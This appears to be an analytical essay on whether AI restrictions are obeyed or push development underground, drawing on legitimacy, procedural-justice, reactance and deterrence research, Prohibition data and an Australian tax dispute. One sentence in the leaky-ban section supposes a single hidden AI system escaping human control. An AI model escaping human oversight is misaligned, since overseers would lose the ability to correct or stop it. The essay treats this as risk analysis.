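# Legitimacy and compliance in AI governance: when restrictions are obeyed and when they drive development underground

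## Legitimacy, compliance and the ways around a rule

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules require testing, record-keeping or disclosure. Some are restrictions, which forbid certain systems outright or keep certain chips, models or services from certain buyers. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both kinds of rule, and campaigners have proposed far broader bans, up to a halt on training frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). A restriction works only if the people it binds comply, or if the authorities can catch those who do not. Psychologists, criminologists and political theorists have long studied why people comply, and much of their work focuses on legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule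 and that people ought to obey it.

Opponents of strict AI rules often warn that a ban would push the work underground, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each raised versions of this worry. The argument is that developers would see a government restriction as unfair, and that their resentment would lead them to stop cooperating with the regulator. The work would then continue where the regulator cannot see it, probably with less care than before.

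Each link in the chain can fail separately. Developers may think the rule is fair, or fair enough. They may think it unfair but get used to it, or keep resenting it but comply because the fines are large. A developer who stops cooperating can do so openly, for example by suing or moving abroad. And a firm that thinks a ban is entirely fair may still hide its work if there is enough money in it. So secret development alone is weak evidence that unfairness caused it.

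### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy can be normative or perceived. An authority has normative legitimacy if it really has the right to rule, whatever people believe. It has perceived legitimacy if the people bound by its rules believe that it has that right and that they should obey. "Legitimacy" alone means perceived legitimacy here, because the argument about AI bans is a prediction about how people will behave, which depends on what they believe.

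The perceived sense of legitimacy goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that every system of authority depends on people's belief in it. That belief can come from tradition, faith in a particular leader, or trust in the legality of the rules. Weber also thought it produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. A new AI regulator has no tradition and seldom has a charismatic leader, so its authority has to depend almost entirely on trust in the legality of its rules.

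Philosophers more often use "legitimacy" in the normative sense. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. An AI safety agency could pass that test by steering laboratories away from accidents they have every reason to avoid, even if most of them despised it, and a popular agency could fail it. The political theorist David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, which is different from their saying that it is legitimate. A developer might tell a pollster that a regulator has no business with AI and still accept that elected legislatures may restrict dangerous products, which is the principle that justifies the regulator's power.

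The psychologist Tom Tyler made Weber's idea measurable by survey. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) distinguishes instrumental reasons for obeying, such as fear of punishment or hope of gain, from normative ones, and argues that the normative ones matter more. *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (Tyler, 2006) describes legitimacy as a psychological property that leads people to see an authority as appropriate, proper and just, and so to defer to it voluntarily. *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* (Tyler, 2009) explains that researchers have measured it by asking whether people feel obliged to obey, whether they trust the authorities, and how warmly they feel towards them. These three measures correlate but are not interchangeable. An engineer can doubt a regulator's competence and still feel bound by the law, so a poll showing low confidence in an agency does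 not show that anyone would disobey it.

Fairness is one cause of legitimacy. Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority makes and applies a decision. Tyler lists a chance to be heard, neutral and consistent decisions, respectful treatment and trustworthy motives; a way to correct errors also belongs on the list. Distributive fairness is fairness in who bears a rule's burdens and who gets its benefits. A rule can easily have one kind of fairness without the other. A cap on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, could follow a year of open hearings and include an appeals process, yet its whole burden could fall on three companies. Tyler claims that procedure matters more than outcome, and researchers have tested this mainly on people's dealings with police, courts and employers. If this also holds for AI developers, it helps regulators, because an agency can give a laboratory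 a fair hearing even when it is about to stop the laboratory's project.

### Whose belief matters

In a police stop, one person decides whether to obey. An AI restriction has several audiences, and they need not agree with one another.

At a company developing AI, executives decide whether the firm complies with a restriction, but engineers decide whether to stay, keep quiet or report what they have seen. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations drop AI projects, lists employee resistance among the causes and notes that workers have often used it against military contracts. A project can stay covert only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet, so a ban that the staff find legitimate may hold even where their employer resents it.

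Users matter most for rules about using AI, where millions of people each have a small stake and little chance of getting caught. The wider public elects the legislature and reports violations. Tyler stresses that legal authorities depend on such voluntary help and that threats do not produce it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) also concerns the public, but as people ruled by AI systems and the private firms behind them. Abiri argues that good performance does not settle who has the right to decide. Social media companies gave far more people a way to speak, but the public still asked who had authorised a handful of firms to set the terms. A regulator with technically excellent limits on AI could face the same question.

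A country's restrictions do not bind foreign governments, but what those governments believe about the restrictions' purpose still matters. They may copy a restriction or help enforce it if they see it as an honest safety measure, but may invite the displaced developers in if they see it as a grab for commercial advantage.

### Other reasons for obeying

Deterrence is obedience based on how likely and how severe people expect punishment to be. In a review of the research, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. These effects are real but usually weak. In a 1993 study of drug laws by Robert MacCoun, differences in perceived risk explained only about five per cent of the variation in behaviour. Because offenders hide, authorities must also spend heavily on surveillance to keep the threat credible.

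Tyler has long argued for the rival approach, and most of this evidence concerns individuals and ordinary crime. A company with a legal department, audited accounts and a known address is an easier target for enforcement. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, mentions a view that white-collar crime responds better to threats than street crime does. The heaviest fines under the EU AI Act reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which most boards will take seriously whatever they think of the EU.

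Self-interest can lead firms to comply even apart from fines, because customers and investors may shy away from a firm in breach. Projects also end for reasons unrelated to a rule. Chappidi and Singh list poor data, high costs, missing expertise and changes of strategy alongside legal worries, so some of the projects that stop after a ban would have stopped anyway. Developers also comply out of habit or because they agree with the rule's aim. A developer who fears advanced AI may welcome a ban and would obey it no matter who issued it.

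In all of these cases, an outside observer sees only that a laboratory has stopped. Legitimacy is clear only when someone obeys a rule they think is mistaken and could safely break.

Firms also evade rules for ordinary business reasons. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI regulation and complex systems, describes firms that respond to heavier obligations by reducing their formal exposure, shifting functions across company or national borders, passing risk to downstream users, or switching to less visible practices. The paper treats these responses as rational adaptation to competition and limited resources, which doesn't require firms to feel wronged.

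### Defiance and reactance

Two theories try to supply the middle of the chain, where unfairness turns into disobedience.

Defiance, in the broad sense, means breaking a rule or resisting the authority behind it because the rule or its enforcement feels unjust. Sherman's narrower theory tries to explain why punishment sometimes reduces offending, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse. *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* (Bouffard and Piquero, 2010) lists four conditions that must occur together for defiance: the offender thinks the punishment is unfair, has weak bonds to society, feels stigmatised by the punishment, and refuses to admit the shame of it. The theory predicts that a person with strong bonds who accepts the shame will offend less, even after an unfair punishment, while a person with strong bonds who denies the shame will offend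 about as much as before.

Sherman meant these principles to cover collective entities as well as individuals, so they can be applied to companies. They do not clearly support the claim that AI developers would go underground. A large developer has strong bonds, including investors, public contracts and staff with mortgages, though an anonymous hobbyist has fewer. Sherman was also explaining how people react to a punishment they have already received, and a developer reading about a new ban has not yet been punished.

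The evidence is also thin. Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had had at least one contact with the police, and they called the support promising. They counted a man as denying shame if he said he had feared nothing after his first contact, though this may show only that he was unafraid. In a 1996 study by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson of people's intentions to commit corporate crime, respondents treated the chance to challenge an unfair law as one of the benefits of breaking it. The criminologist Braithwaite (2018) takes the strongest position, arguing that defiance outweighs deterrence under most conditions and that threats should come after better strategies have failed.

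Psychological reactance is a more general idea, from a 1966 theory by Jack Brehm. People believe they have certain freedoms, and when something threatens or removes one, they feel an urge to get it back. In *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues (2026) class an outright ban as the removal of a freedom and attempted persuasion as only a threat to one. People may restore the freedom directly, by doing the forbidden thing. For example, underage American college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also restore it indirectly, by watching or encouraging others, or they may relieve the discomfort by disparaging whoever made the rule. A developer who insults the regulator online but still complies is therefore consistent with the theory. If nothing works, people may give up, in a state close to learned helplessness.

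Reactance also seems to depend on how certain a restriction is. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower city speed limits. Some then read that the new limits would definitely take effect, others that they would probably pass a vote. Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than a control group did, while those who thought it was only likely tended to like it less. Both effects came from frequent drivers, who had more to lose. A second experiment, with 258 American adults and a ban on using phones while driving, produced the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people come to accept restrictions that are certain and resist those that are not, including rules that are hard to enforce or might not last. If this carries over to AI, a weak or uncertain ban would cause more resentment than a firm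 one. However, the experiments measured attitudes over only a few minutes, and nobody's livelihood was at stake.

Reactance also does not require unfairness. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, had 57 Austrian students imagine a landlord refusing to let a flat to them. For some, the landlord hung up without giving a reason; for others, he apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused him trouble. The two groups scored 3.84 and 3.78 on a five-point scale of reactance, compared with 2.19 for students who imagined getting the flat. They were also about equally angry, and the explanation only delayed the rise in heart rate. The study was small and the refusal was imagined, but it suggests caution about treating anger at a new rule as a sign that the rule is illegitimate.

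### Four responses to a ban

Suppose the restriction is in place and a developer would rather it were not. There are four broad things the developer can do.

The first is stopping. A firm planning software that infers employees' emotions from their faces may drop it because the EU AI Act prohibits most uses of that kind. Stopping is easy to undercount because a project that nobody began produces no incident or news story. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and found 91 cases in which someone had abandoned a system, 85% of them after it was in use.

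Avoision is conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) characterise it as conduct that obeys the letter of the law, works against the law's purpose and is profitable. Their older examples include seed producers who, once the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. In AI, a firm might add a human reviewer to an automated system and argue that the result is no longer an "AI system" under the EU AI Act. Compliance may cost as much as €400,000, which gives firms a motive to try this.

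Relocation means moving the activity to a place that allows it. Chappidi and Singh use the term "regulatory flight" for organisations that choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Concealment means continuing in secret where the activity is forbidden. For example, if a country capped the compute for a training run, a laboratory might exceed the cap in an undeclared data centre.

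Only concealment is "underground" in the strict sense. A firm that stops has nothing to hide. Avoision happens in the open, often backed by a legal opinion, and the regulator can respond by redrafting the rule. A project that relocates is beyond the first regulator's reach, but the host government can see it and could regulate it, and the project can publish papers and hire under its own name. It may be safer or more reckless there than it was at home. Concealed work has to be detected, which is a different and usually harder job than redrafting a rule. When opponents of a ban point to firms leaving the country, they show that firms can escape the ban by moving, but not that the ban creates secret laboratories.

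### When a leaky ban still lowers harm

A ban may still be worth having even if some people evade it. Suppose harm is proportional to the volume of an activity. After the ban, a share *s* of the activity continues elsewhere or in secret, and each remaining unit does *k* times as much harm as before. Total harm is then *s × k* times its old level, so the ban reduces harm only if *k* is below 1/*s*. If a tenth of the activity continues, the ban reduces total harm as long as each remaining unit is less than ten times as harmful as before. If nine tenths continue, an increase of about 11% in the harm per unit cancels the benefit.

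Alcohol prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, provides real numbers for this calculation. Illegal sales left no reliable records, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to between 60 and 70% within several years. The break-even *k* therefore fell from about 3.3 to between 1.4 and 1.7. In the early years, the ban would still have reduced total harm even if each drink had become three times as harmful, but later a 50% increase in harm per drink might have cancelled the benefit.

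Some drinks did become more dangerous. *From Prohibition to Regulation*, an article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, describes adulterated and even poisonous alcohol, and massive, mostly open violation of the law. It is harder to say how much average harm rose. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that constitutional prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10 to 20%, so *s × k* for that disease was 0.8 to 0.9. If 60 to 70% of the drinking continued, *k* was between about 1.1 and 1.5. But the gap between the cirrhosis and consumption estimates may only mean that drinking fell less than Miron and Zwiebel thought. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect on consumption was modest and possibly even positive. In that case *s* was close to 1 and *k* could hardly have risen.

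Miron offered three explanations. Drinkers may not have cared much about price. A "forbidden fruit" effect, another name for reactance, may have made alcohol more attractive. Or black-market sellers may have evaded the law so cheaply that prices barely rose. Existing data gave some support to this last explanation. So resentment is only one possible explanation, even in the standard example of a ban that backfired.

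For AI, the share *s* should compare the activity with what would have happened without the ban, rather than with the previous year's level, because the field is growing fast. If training runs would have grown tenfold but instead stay flat, *s* is 0.1, even though a count of laboratories would show no change. Work that moves abroad and work that goes into hiding also need separate values of *k*. In an invented example with 100 equally harmful projects, 70 stop, 20 move abroad unchanged, and 10 go into hiding and become five times as dangerous. Total harm falls from 100 to 70. If the hidden projects become nine times as dangerous instead, total harm rises to 110.

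The sum leaves out the burdens of enforcement, including the many people imprisoned under Prohibition, and the benefits lost when useful work stops. Its weakest assumption for AI is that harm is proportional to the amount of activity. If the danger is that a single system escapes human control, one hidden project could carry most of the risk, and closing half the laboratories might reduce it by much less than half. But a ban that many small projects evade could still remove nearly all the risk if the danger appears only at a scale that no hidden project can afford.

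Judging any actual restriction, whether on encryption software, Bitcoin mining or AI chips, means answering four questions:

1. Who thought the rule unfair? Developers, staff, users, the public and foreign governments may give different answers, and complaints from people who stood to lose money need some discounting.
2. How much of the activity stopped, compared with what would have happened otherwise?
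3. How much moved, and how much went into hiding?
4. Did resentment drive the evasion, or did profit, fear, convenience or weak detection? One useful check is whether people who thought the rule fair evaded it just as often.

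## Whether people obey authorities they consider fair

If developers evade AI rules because they think the rules are unfair, fairer rules should improve compliance. Tom Tyler's theory is the best-developed version of this idea, and researchers have tested it for more than three decades, mostly on people's dealings with the police. The theory has two steps. First, when an authority treats people fairly, they come to see it as legitimate. Second, people who see an authority as legitimate obey its rules, including rules they dislike and could probably break without getting caught.

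Psychologists explain the first step in different ways. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied how people judge trials, argued that litigants want a say because it gives them some control over the verdict. In 1988 Allan Lind and Tyler pointed out that people also value polite treatment, which doesn't affect the verdict. They suggested that people take fair treatment as a sign that they have standing in the group the authority represents. A laboratory with a billion-dollar project at stake wants control over a regulator's decision. It is less obvious that a corporation needs reassurance about its standing, although its staff may.

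### The Chicago study

Tyler tested the theory in Chicago and reported the results in *Why People Obey the Law*. Hamilton (1991) describes the design in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984, for about 25 minutes each, and called back 804 of them a year later. They asked residents about their views of the police and courts, and how often they broke everyday laws such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. To see how experience changes opinion, Tyler looked separately at people who had recently dealt with the police or courts and had something at stake (652 in the first round and 291 in the second).

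Tyler found that the belief that breaking the law is morally wrong and the belief that the authorities are legitimate best predicted whether people obeyed the law. Fear of punishment mattered less. He concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. Among people with recent experience of the police or courts, the fairness of the procedure affected their views of legitimacy more than whether they got the result they wanted. They judged fairness largely by factors such as whether they had been able to state their case.

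People's moral beliefs give them more reason to obey some laws than others. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler notes that parts of the American public see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking rules. Many AI engineers probably see nothing wrong with training a large model either, so a cap on training would have to rely more on legitimacy than a law against theft does.

Hamilton admired the study but advised caution about its most complex results, which came from the smallest groups. Tyler's statistical models are theories about what causes what, and other models might fit the same answers. Tyler's book also cites other researchers as saying that revolutionary leaders complain mostly about who gets what and much less about procedure. Hamilton therefore suggests that fair procedure may give an authority time, but perhaps not when people's losses are severe. A firm whose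 main product has just become illegal is closer to that situation than a driver with a speeding ticket is.

### Fair treatment and compliance in pooled studies

Many studies followed the Chicago one. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance* (Walters and Bolger, 2019) combined 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018, with 95 separate samples, 196 correlations and 112,313 people. The average correlation between perceived fair treatment and legitimacy was 0.47, which is fairly strong for survey research. The correlation between legitimacy and compliance was only 0.14, and between fair treatment and compliance 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so legitimacy accounts for about 2% of the differences in compliance.

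Walters and Bolger then estimated all the links together to see whether fair treatment affects compliance directly or only by raising legitimacy. They did this once for all the samples and once for the 12 longitudinal ones, which follow the same people over time and so give a better idea of what comes first. Each figure below is the change in the second item, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the first. The last two rows hold the other possible cause constant.

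| Link | All 95 samples | 12 longitudinal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment to legitimacy | 0.455 | 0.323 |
| Legitimacy to compliance | 0.115 | 0.215 |
| Fair treatment directly to compliance | 0.053 | −0.007 (not significant) |

In the longitudinal samples, the direct link between perceived fairness and compliance disappears but the indirect link through legitimacy remains, as Tyler's theory predicts. The indirect link is weak, however. If perceived fairness fell by a full standard deviation, which is a large drop, the model would predict a fall in compliance of only about 0.07 standard deviations (0.323 × 0.215, the product of the link's two parts). The theory's supporters usually present these results as a reason to treat people well, but the results also imply that treating people badly reduces obedience less than opponents of strict AI rules tend to assume.

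The correlations behind these averages vary a lot. In the 2010 European Social Survey, which supplied 27 of the samples, one per country, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance ranged from about zero in Ukraine and Bulgaria to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain. The longitudinal result is also less secure than it looks, because only five of the 12 samples measured all three things. Walters and Bolger found modest signs that researchers had left weaker longitudinal results unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the simple correlation between legitimacy and compliance from 0.225 to 0.190.

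All of these studies measure what people think of their treatment, but a regulator would want to know what happens when an authority tries to behave more fairly. *Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 41 evaluations of police programmes that either aimed to raise legitimacy or used at least one element of procedural justice. Most of the programmes were forms of community policing. Others included meetings between offenders and victims, and new ways of handling complaints.

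The review reports its results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. For compliance and cooperation together, the ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.32). If half of people would have complied anyway, a ratio of 1.62 raises that to about 62%. Satisfaction and confidence also rose (1.75), as did the feeling of having been treated fairly (1.47). For legitimacy the ratio was 1.58, but the interval ran from 0.85 to 2.95, so the effect was not statistically significant.

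This fits poorly with Tyler's model, in which fair treatment increases compliance by increasing legitimacy. If a programme improves compliance without changing legitimacy, it must work in some other way. People may simply be more helpful to a polite officer, with no change in their view of the police. However, the estimated effect on legitimacy was almost as large as the one on compliance, and it came from only seven evaluations, so the review could easily have missed a real effect.

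The effect of fair treatment also depends on the kind of compliance. Mazerolle and colleagues had to combine compliance with cooperation because so few evaluations measured either, and much of what they counted was behaviour towards the police. They found no effect on reoffending. An AI agency that treats laboratories courteously might therefore get prompt replies without changing what the laboratories do when unobserved.

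### The dispute over cause and effect

Only four of the 30 documents in that review described randomised experiments. This shortage led to the main challenge to Tyler's theory, which the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They accepted that surveys consistently link fair treatment to legitimacy and, with a few exceptions, legitimacy to compliance, but argued that no one had shown these links to be causal.

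The causation could also run in the other direction. People who break the law may excuse themselves by deciding that the police are unfair, and people who already trust the police may see the same police stop as fairer. Walters and Bolger mention an earlier study of young male offenders that is consistent with this. Seeing the authorities as legitimate at 18 predicted seeing them as fair at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict perceived legitimacy at 19. A third factor, such as a strict upbringing, could also produce both the beliefs and the behaviour. Many studies also rely on people's own reports of their offences, and respondents who want to look respectable may exaggerate both their good conduct and their respect for the police.

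Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer research and reached much the same conclusion. They argued that people's views of the law build up over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to shift them. Critics, they said, had missed this point and read them as merely asking for more randomised trials. They particularly doubt that fair policing reduces crimes such as robbery and assault, because the laws against those already have deep and lasting support. That last argument applies less to AI, because a compute cap and opinions about the agency enforcing it would both be new, so early encounters could matter more.

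Tyler replied in the same 2017 volume. He conceded that little research had tested the full chain within policing, but argued that large bodies of work in social psychology and management made the chain plausible in that setting. Nagin and Telep welcomed the concession. They still disagreed with Tyler, mostly about what to advise. Tyler thought the evidence was good enough for reforms to go ahead, while Nagin and Telep wanted policymakers to be told plainly how weak it was.

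Several researchers have since tried to establish cause. For *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues (2019) had nearly 400 teenagers from a long-running New Hampshire survey read about an adolescent who asks a police officer for a permit. The officer always refuses, but in some versions lets the adolescent speak first, and in some decides impartially. Both changes made the officer seem fairer and more legitimate. The teenagers' earlier opinions of the police had no effect on how fair they thought the officer was, which is evidence against the idea that people see police as fair because they already approve of them. But teenagers who had broken more laws judged the officer less fair in two of three comparisons, so breaking the law may itself lead people to see police as unfair.

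The result is useful for AI policy because the officer always said no, and a hearing still made the officer seem more legitimate. But the teenagers were judging a refusal given to somebody else, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone would have obeyed it. The Austrian experiment with the imaginary landlord, in which a polite explanation left would-be tenants just as angry, suggests that people can take a refusal harder when they are the ones refused.

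Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, found clearer support for Tyler's theory. Pósch reanalysed a poorly implemented randomised trial of police encounters in Scotland and ran further experiments on people recruited online in Britain and the United States, and most of the results supported the theory. Pósch also distinguished two parts of legitimacy, finding that a felt duty to obey affected compliance with the law, while a sense of sharing the police's values affected willingness to cooperate with them. An AI regulator may need both, because a laboratory might halt a training run out of duty alone, but an engineer would probably have to share the regulator's aims to report a hidden one.

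*Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) reports a larger, more recent test with less encouraging results. A representative sample of 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop. Better treatment by the officer raised legitimacy but had no detectable effect on compliance. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers and ran placebo tests, which check for effects where the theory predicts none. These checks found problems that weakened even the causal claim about legitimacy. Together with the pooled surveys, the experiments support the first step of Tyler's model reasonably well and the second much less.

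Thacher (2019) raises a different objection in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, that procedural justice concerns how officials use their power and leaves aside whether they should use it at all. As head of the Chicago police, Garry McCarthy had officers explain each street stop politely, which he called "selling" the stop. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. In Milwaukee, by contrast, surveys had shown that people's support for the police depended a good deal on whether a stop ended in a ticket or a search, and the department told officers to give warnings where they could. An agency that wants AI developers to accept a restriction can likewise explain the rule better or make it less burdensome. Thacher worries that the first approach can become manipulation, winning perceived legitimacy for a rule that has no normative legitimacy.

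### Experiments that vary the authority itself

Surveys and imagined traffic stops cannot easily show whether people are responding to a rule's content or to how it came about. Economists can separate the two by giving people the same rule from different sources and paying them according to how they behave.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had American students play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by cheating, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. After ten rounds, groups of four voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. A computer then randomly either counted the votes or ignored them and imposed an outcome. Some groups therefore got the fine because they had voted for it, and others got the same fine by chance.

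In the first round afterwards, about 70% of students cooperated where the group had voted for the fine, compared with about half where the computer had imposed it. Groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people, so the researchers also compared only students who had voted for it. About 80% of them cooperated when the vote decided the outcome, and just under 60% when the computer imposed the fine. The source of the rule evidently mattered, though the reason may not have been fairness. Players also learned from a successful vote that others wanted the fine, which made it safer to trust them. An industry vote might have the same effect on AI developers who would accept a limit if they were sure their rivals would too.

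In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) varied the enforcer rather than the rule in a game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer groups. Each farmer received some money and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers topped up and shared out equally. In some games nobody could punish those who gave little. In others a single monitor could, chosen either by the farmers' vote or by lottery. Farmers gave more when there was a monitor, and more still when they had elected the monitor. Those who deferred most to the monitor also cooperated more in their real producer groups, so the game seems to have reflected some of their ordinary behaviour. Legitimacy may not explain the whole gain from elections, because an election can also pick a better monitor than a lottery does.

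Both experiments concern authorities that people chose for themselves. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, 2006) tested how people respond to restrictions. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number to another, the principal, who received double. The principal could leave the agent free or demand a minimum. The agents, students in Zurich, gave an average of 25.1 points when free, but only 12.2 when the principal demanded at least 5. When the minimum was 10, they gave 23.0 if left free and 17.5 if the principal demanded it. When it was 20, they gave 26.7 and 25.4, so the principal received only slightly less by demanding it.

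Many agents who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Agents were more generous when the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum, which suggests that they had objected to the distrust more than to the limit. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, similarly claim that threats in law can weaken people's own commitment to rules and authorities. However, when Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people, control again made some agents less generous, but the effect was usually too small to cancel the benefits of control.

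Falk and Kosfeld's experiment shows that people under control may stop doing more than the rules require. It doesn't show that control leads people to break rules, because nobody in the game could give less than the minimum. An AI regulator could similarly lose voluntary help, such as early warnings about a dangerous capability or access that the law doesn't require a laboratory to give. A weak rule that signals distrust is the worst choice on this evidence, because it offends people and secures little from them.

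### From traffic stops to AI companies

Most participants in this research were citizens thinking about the police, or players in games with small sums at stake. The laws were often ones people break for convenience. Someone who speeds gains a few minutes, whereas a company that secretly trains a frontier model might gain a lead worth billions of dollars. Legitimacy explains little of the difference in compliance even when temptation is modest. It is unlikely to explain more when the incentives are that large, although nobody has made the comparison.

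A secret project depends on its staff keeping quiet, and they are more like the people in these studies than the board is. An engineer asked to help hide a training run gets a small part of the profit, risks prosecution, and has opinions about the regulator. Fair treatment by the regulator may therefore influence staff more than it influences the board.

The voting experiments are harder to apply to AI because the students and farmers helped choose the rule or the enforcer that bound them, while a national restriction on AI would come from a legislature in which developers are a tiny minority. Developers could feel that even a thoroughly democratic law was imposed on them. Letting companies vote on their own limits would solve that problem but would make weak limits more likely. Regulators could instead give developers a say over details, such as how to measure compute or how appeals work,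 but not over the limit itself. No experiment described here tests whether this partial influence is enough.

None of the researchers measured relocation or concealment either. The surveys asked about offences such as speeding, which do not involve moving abroad, and players in the games could not hide their points. Studies of taxpayers, nursing homes and company managers come closer to the AI case, because the people in them could lose real money and some could hide what they did.

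## How taxpayers and businesses reacted to regulators they thought unfair

One of the best-documented cases of people defying a regulator they thought unfair began in Australia in the 1990s, when about 42,000 people invested in schemes that promoters sold largely on their tax benefits. One scheme, Oracle, offered a stake in a business that ran personal-development workshops. An investor paid in A$10,000, borrowed A$30,000 from Oracle's own finance company and claimed the whole A$40,000 as a tax deduction. Some investors got a refund of up to A$19,400, which was A$9,400 more than they had paid in. They had to repay the loan only from the business's profits, so they owed nothing if it made none. Murphy (2004), in *Procedural justice and tax compliance*, puts the deductions from all the schemes at more than A$4 billion.

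The Australian Taxation Office began investigating such schemes in 1987 but did not act against investors until 1998. It decided that they had joined mainly to get a tax benefit, which brought them under the law against tax avoidance. It cancelled deductions going back as far as six years and demanded the tax immediately, with interest and penalties. The delay had made the debts larger, because early refunds encouraged people to invest again and interest ran from the date of the original claim. One woman expected a bill of about A$10,000 and got one for A$40,000. By October 2001, three and a half years after the first demands, more than half of the investors were still refusing to settle.

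That month Murphy interviewed 29 investors in and around Kalgoorlie, a gold-mining town. Twenty-five said they had asked an accountant, a solicitor or another independent adviser whether their scheme was legitimate. Most considered themselves honest taxpayers, and they were angry about how the Tax Office had treated them. It had given them no personal warning. Its letters were hard to understand, threatened recovery action within 14 days and in some cases arrived just before Christmas. Many investors thought the letters were calling them tax cheats, although the letters never used those words.

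Eleven of the 29 investors had joined "fighting funds", groups that lobbied for investors and challenged the Tax Office in court. Six were waiting for court rulings before deciding what to do, and five had filed for bankruptcy or were seriously considering it. Two refused to pay, and one ignored the matter. Only four had paid, settled or tried to settle. Nearly all of this resistance was open, but several investors also said they now wanted to pay as little tax as possible. One had started paying tradesmen in cash so that they could conceal the income. The investor gave resentment as the reason, but saving money may also have been a motive, since customers who pay cash often get a discount.

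Some disgruntled taxpayers turn instead to avoision, which falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Murphy cites survey research in which people who sought out advisers known for exploiting loopholes were less likely than other taxpayers to see the Tax Office as legitimate. As with the surveys about the police, it is hard to know whether they doubted its legitimacy before or after they sought out these advisers.

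Murphy found the 29 investors partly through the most outspoken people in town, so they may have been angrier than most. But a survey of 2,292 scheme investors gave similar results. Murphy's later article *Regulating more effectively* (2005) uses longitudinal surveys to argue that threats can undermine the Tax Office's legitimacy and that this can affect later compliance, the reverse of the process in Tyler's model.

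The standoff largely ended in February 2002, when the Tax Office offered to drop penalties and interest for investors who had been victims of aggressive marketing and bad advice, and to give them two years to pay, interest-free. This time the Tax Office explained the offer thoroughly and respectfully, and 87% of investors accepted. Murphy thinks it worked because the Tax Office had stopped treating them as cheats. But the offer also made the debts much smaller, and it warned investors what they might face if they refused, given the outcome of a recent court case. Because the tone, the size of the debts and the legal risk all changed at once, we can't tell from the acceptance rate which mattered most. At least some investors had been holding out because they thought they might win in court. One court later sided with investors, although three others supported the Tax Office.

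### Resistance and disengagement

The social scientist Valerie Braithwaite developed a way of classifying people's attitudes to an authority that makes demands on them. Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart, in *Taxation threat, motivational postures, and responsive regulation*, start from the idea that such an authority is always something of a threat. People respond by keeping a certain distance from it, and they explain that distance in a way that protects them from its disapproval. Braithwaite calls these attitudes motivational postures, and *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities* (2012) lists five:

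| Posture | Attitude to the authority |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Its purpose is right and people should help it |
| Capitulation | It is in charge, so it is best to go along with it |
| Resistance | It uses its power badly and should behave better |
| Disengagement | What it wants no longer matters |
| Game playing | Its rules are there to be got round |

Braithwaite calls resistance "resistant defiance" and groups disengagement and game playing as "dismissive defiance". A resister still wants something from the authority and so has a reason to complain, sue or lobby, while someone who has disengaged no longer sees any point in arguing. Disengagement is therefore the posture closest to going underground, and game playing is closer to avoision. But these postures describe attitudes, and a disengaged taxpayer may still pay on time.

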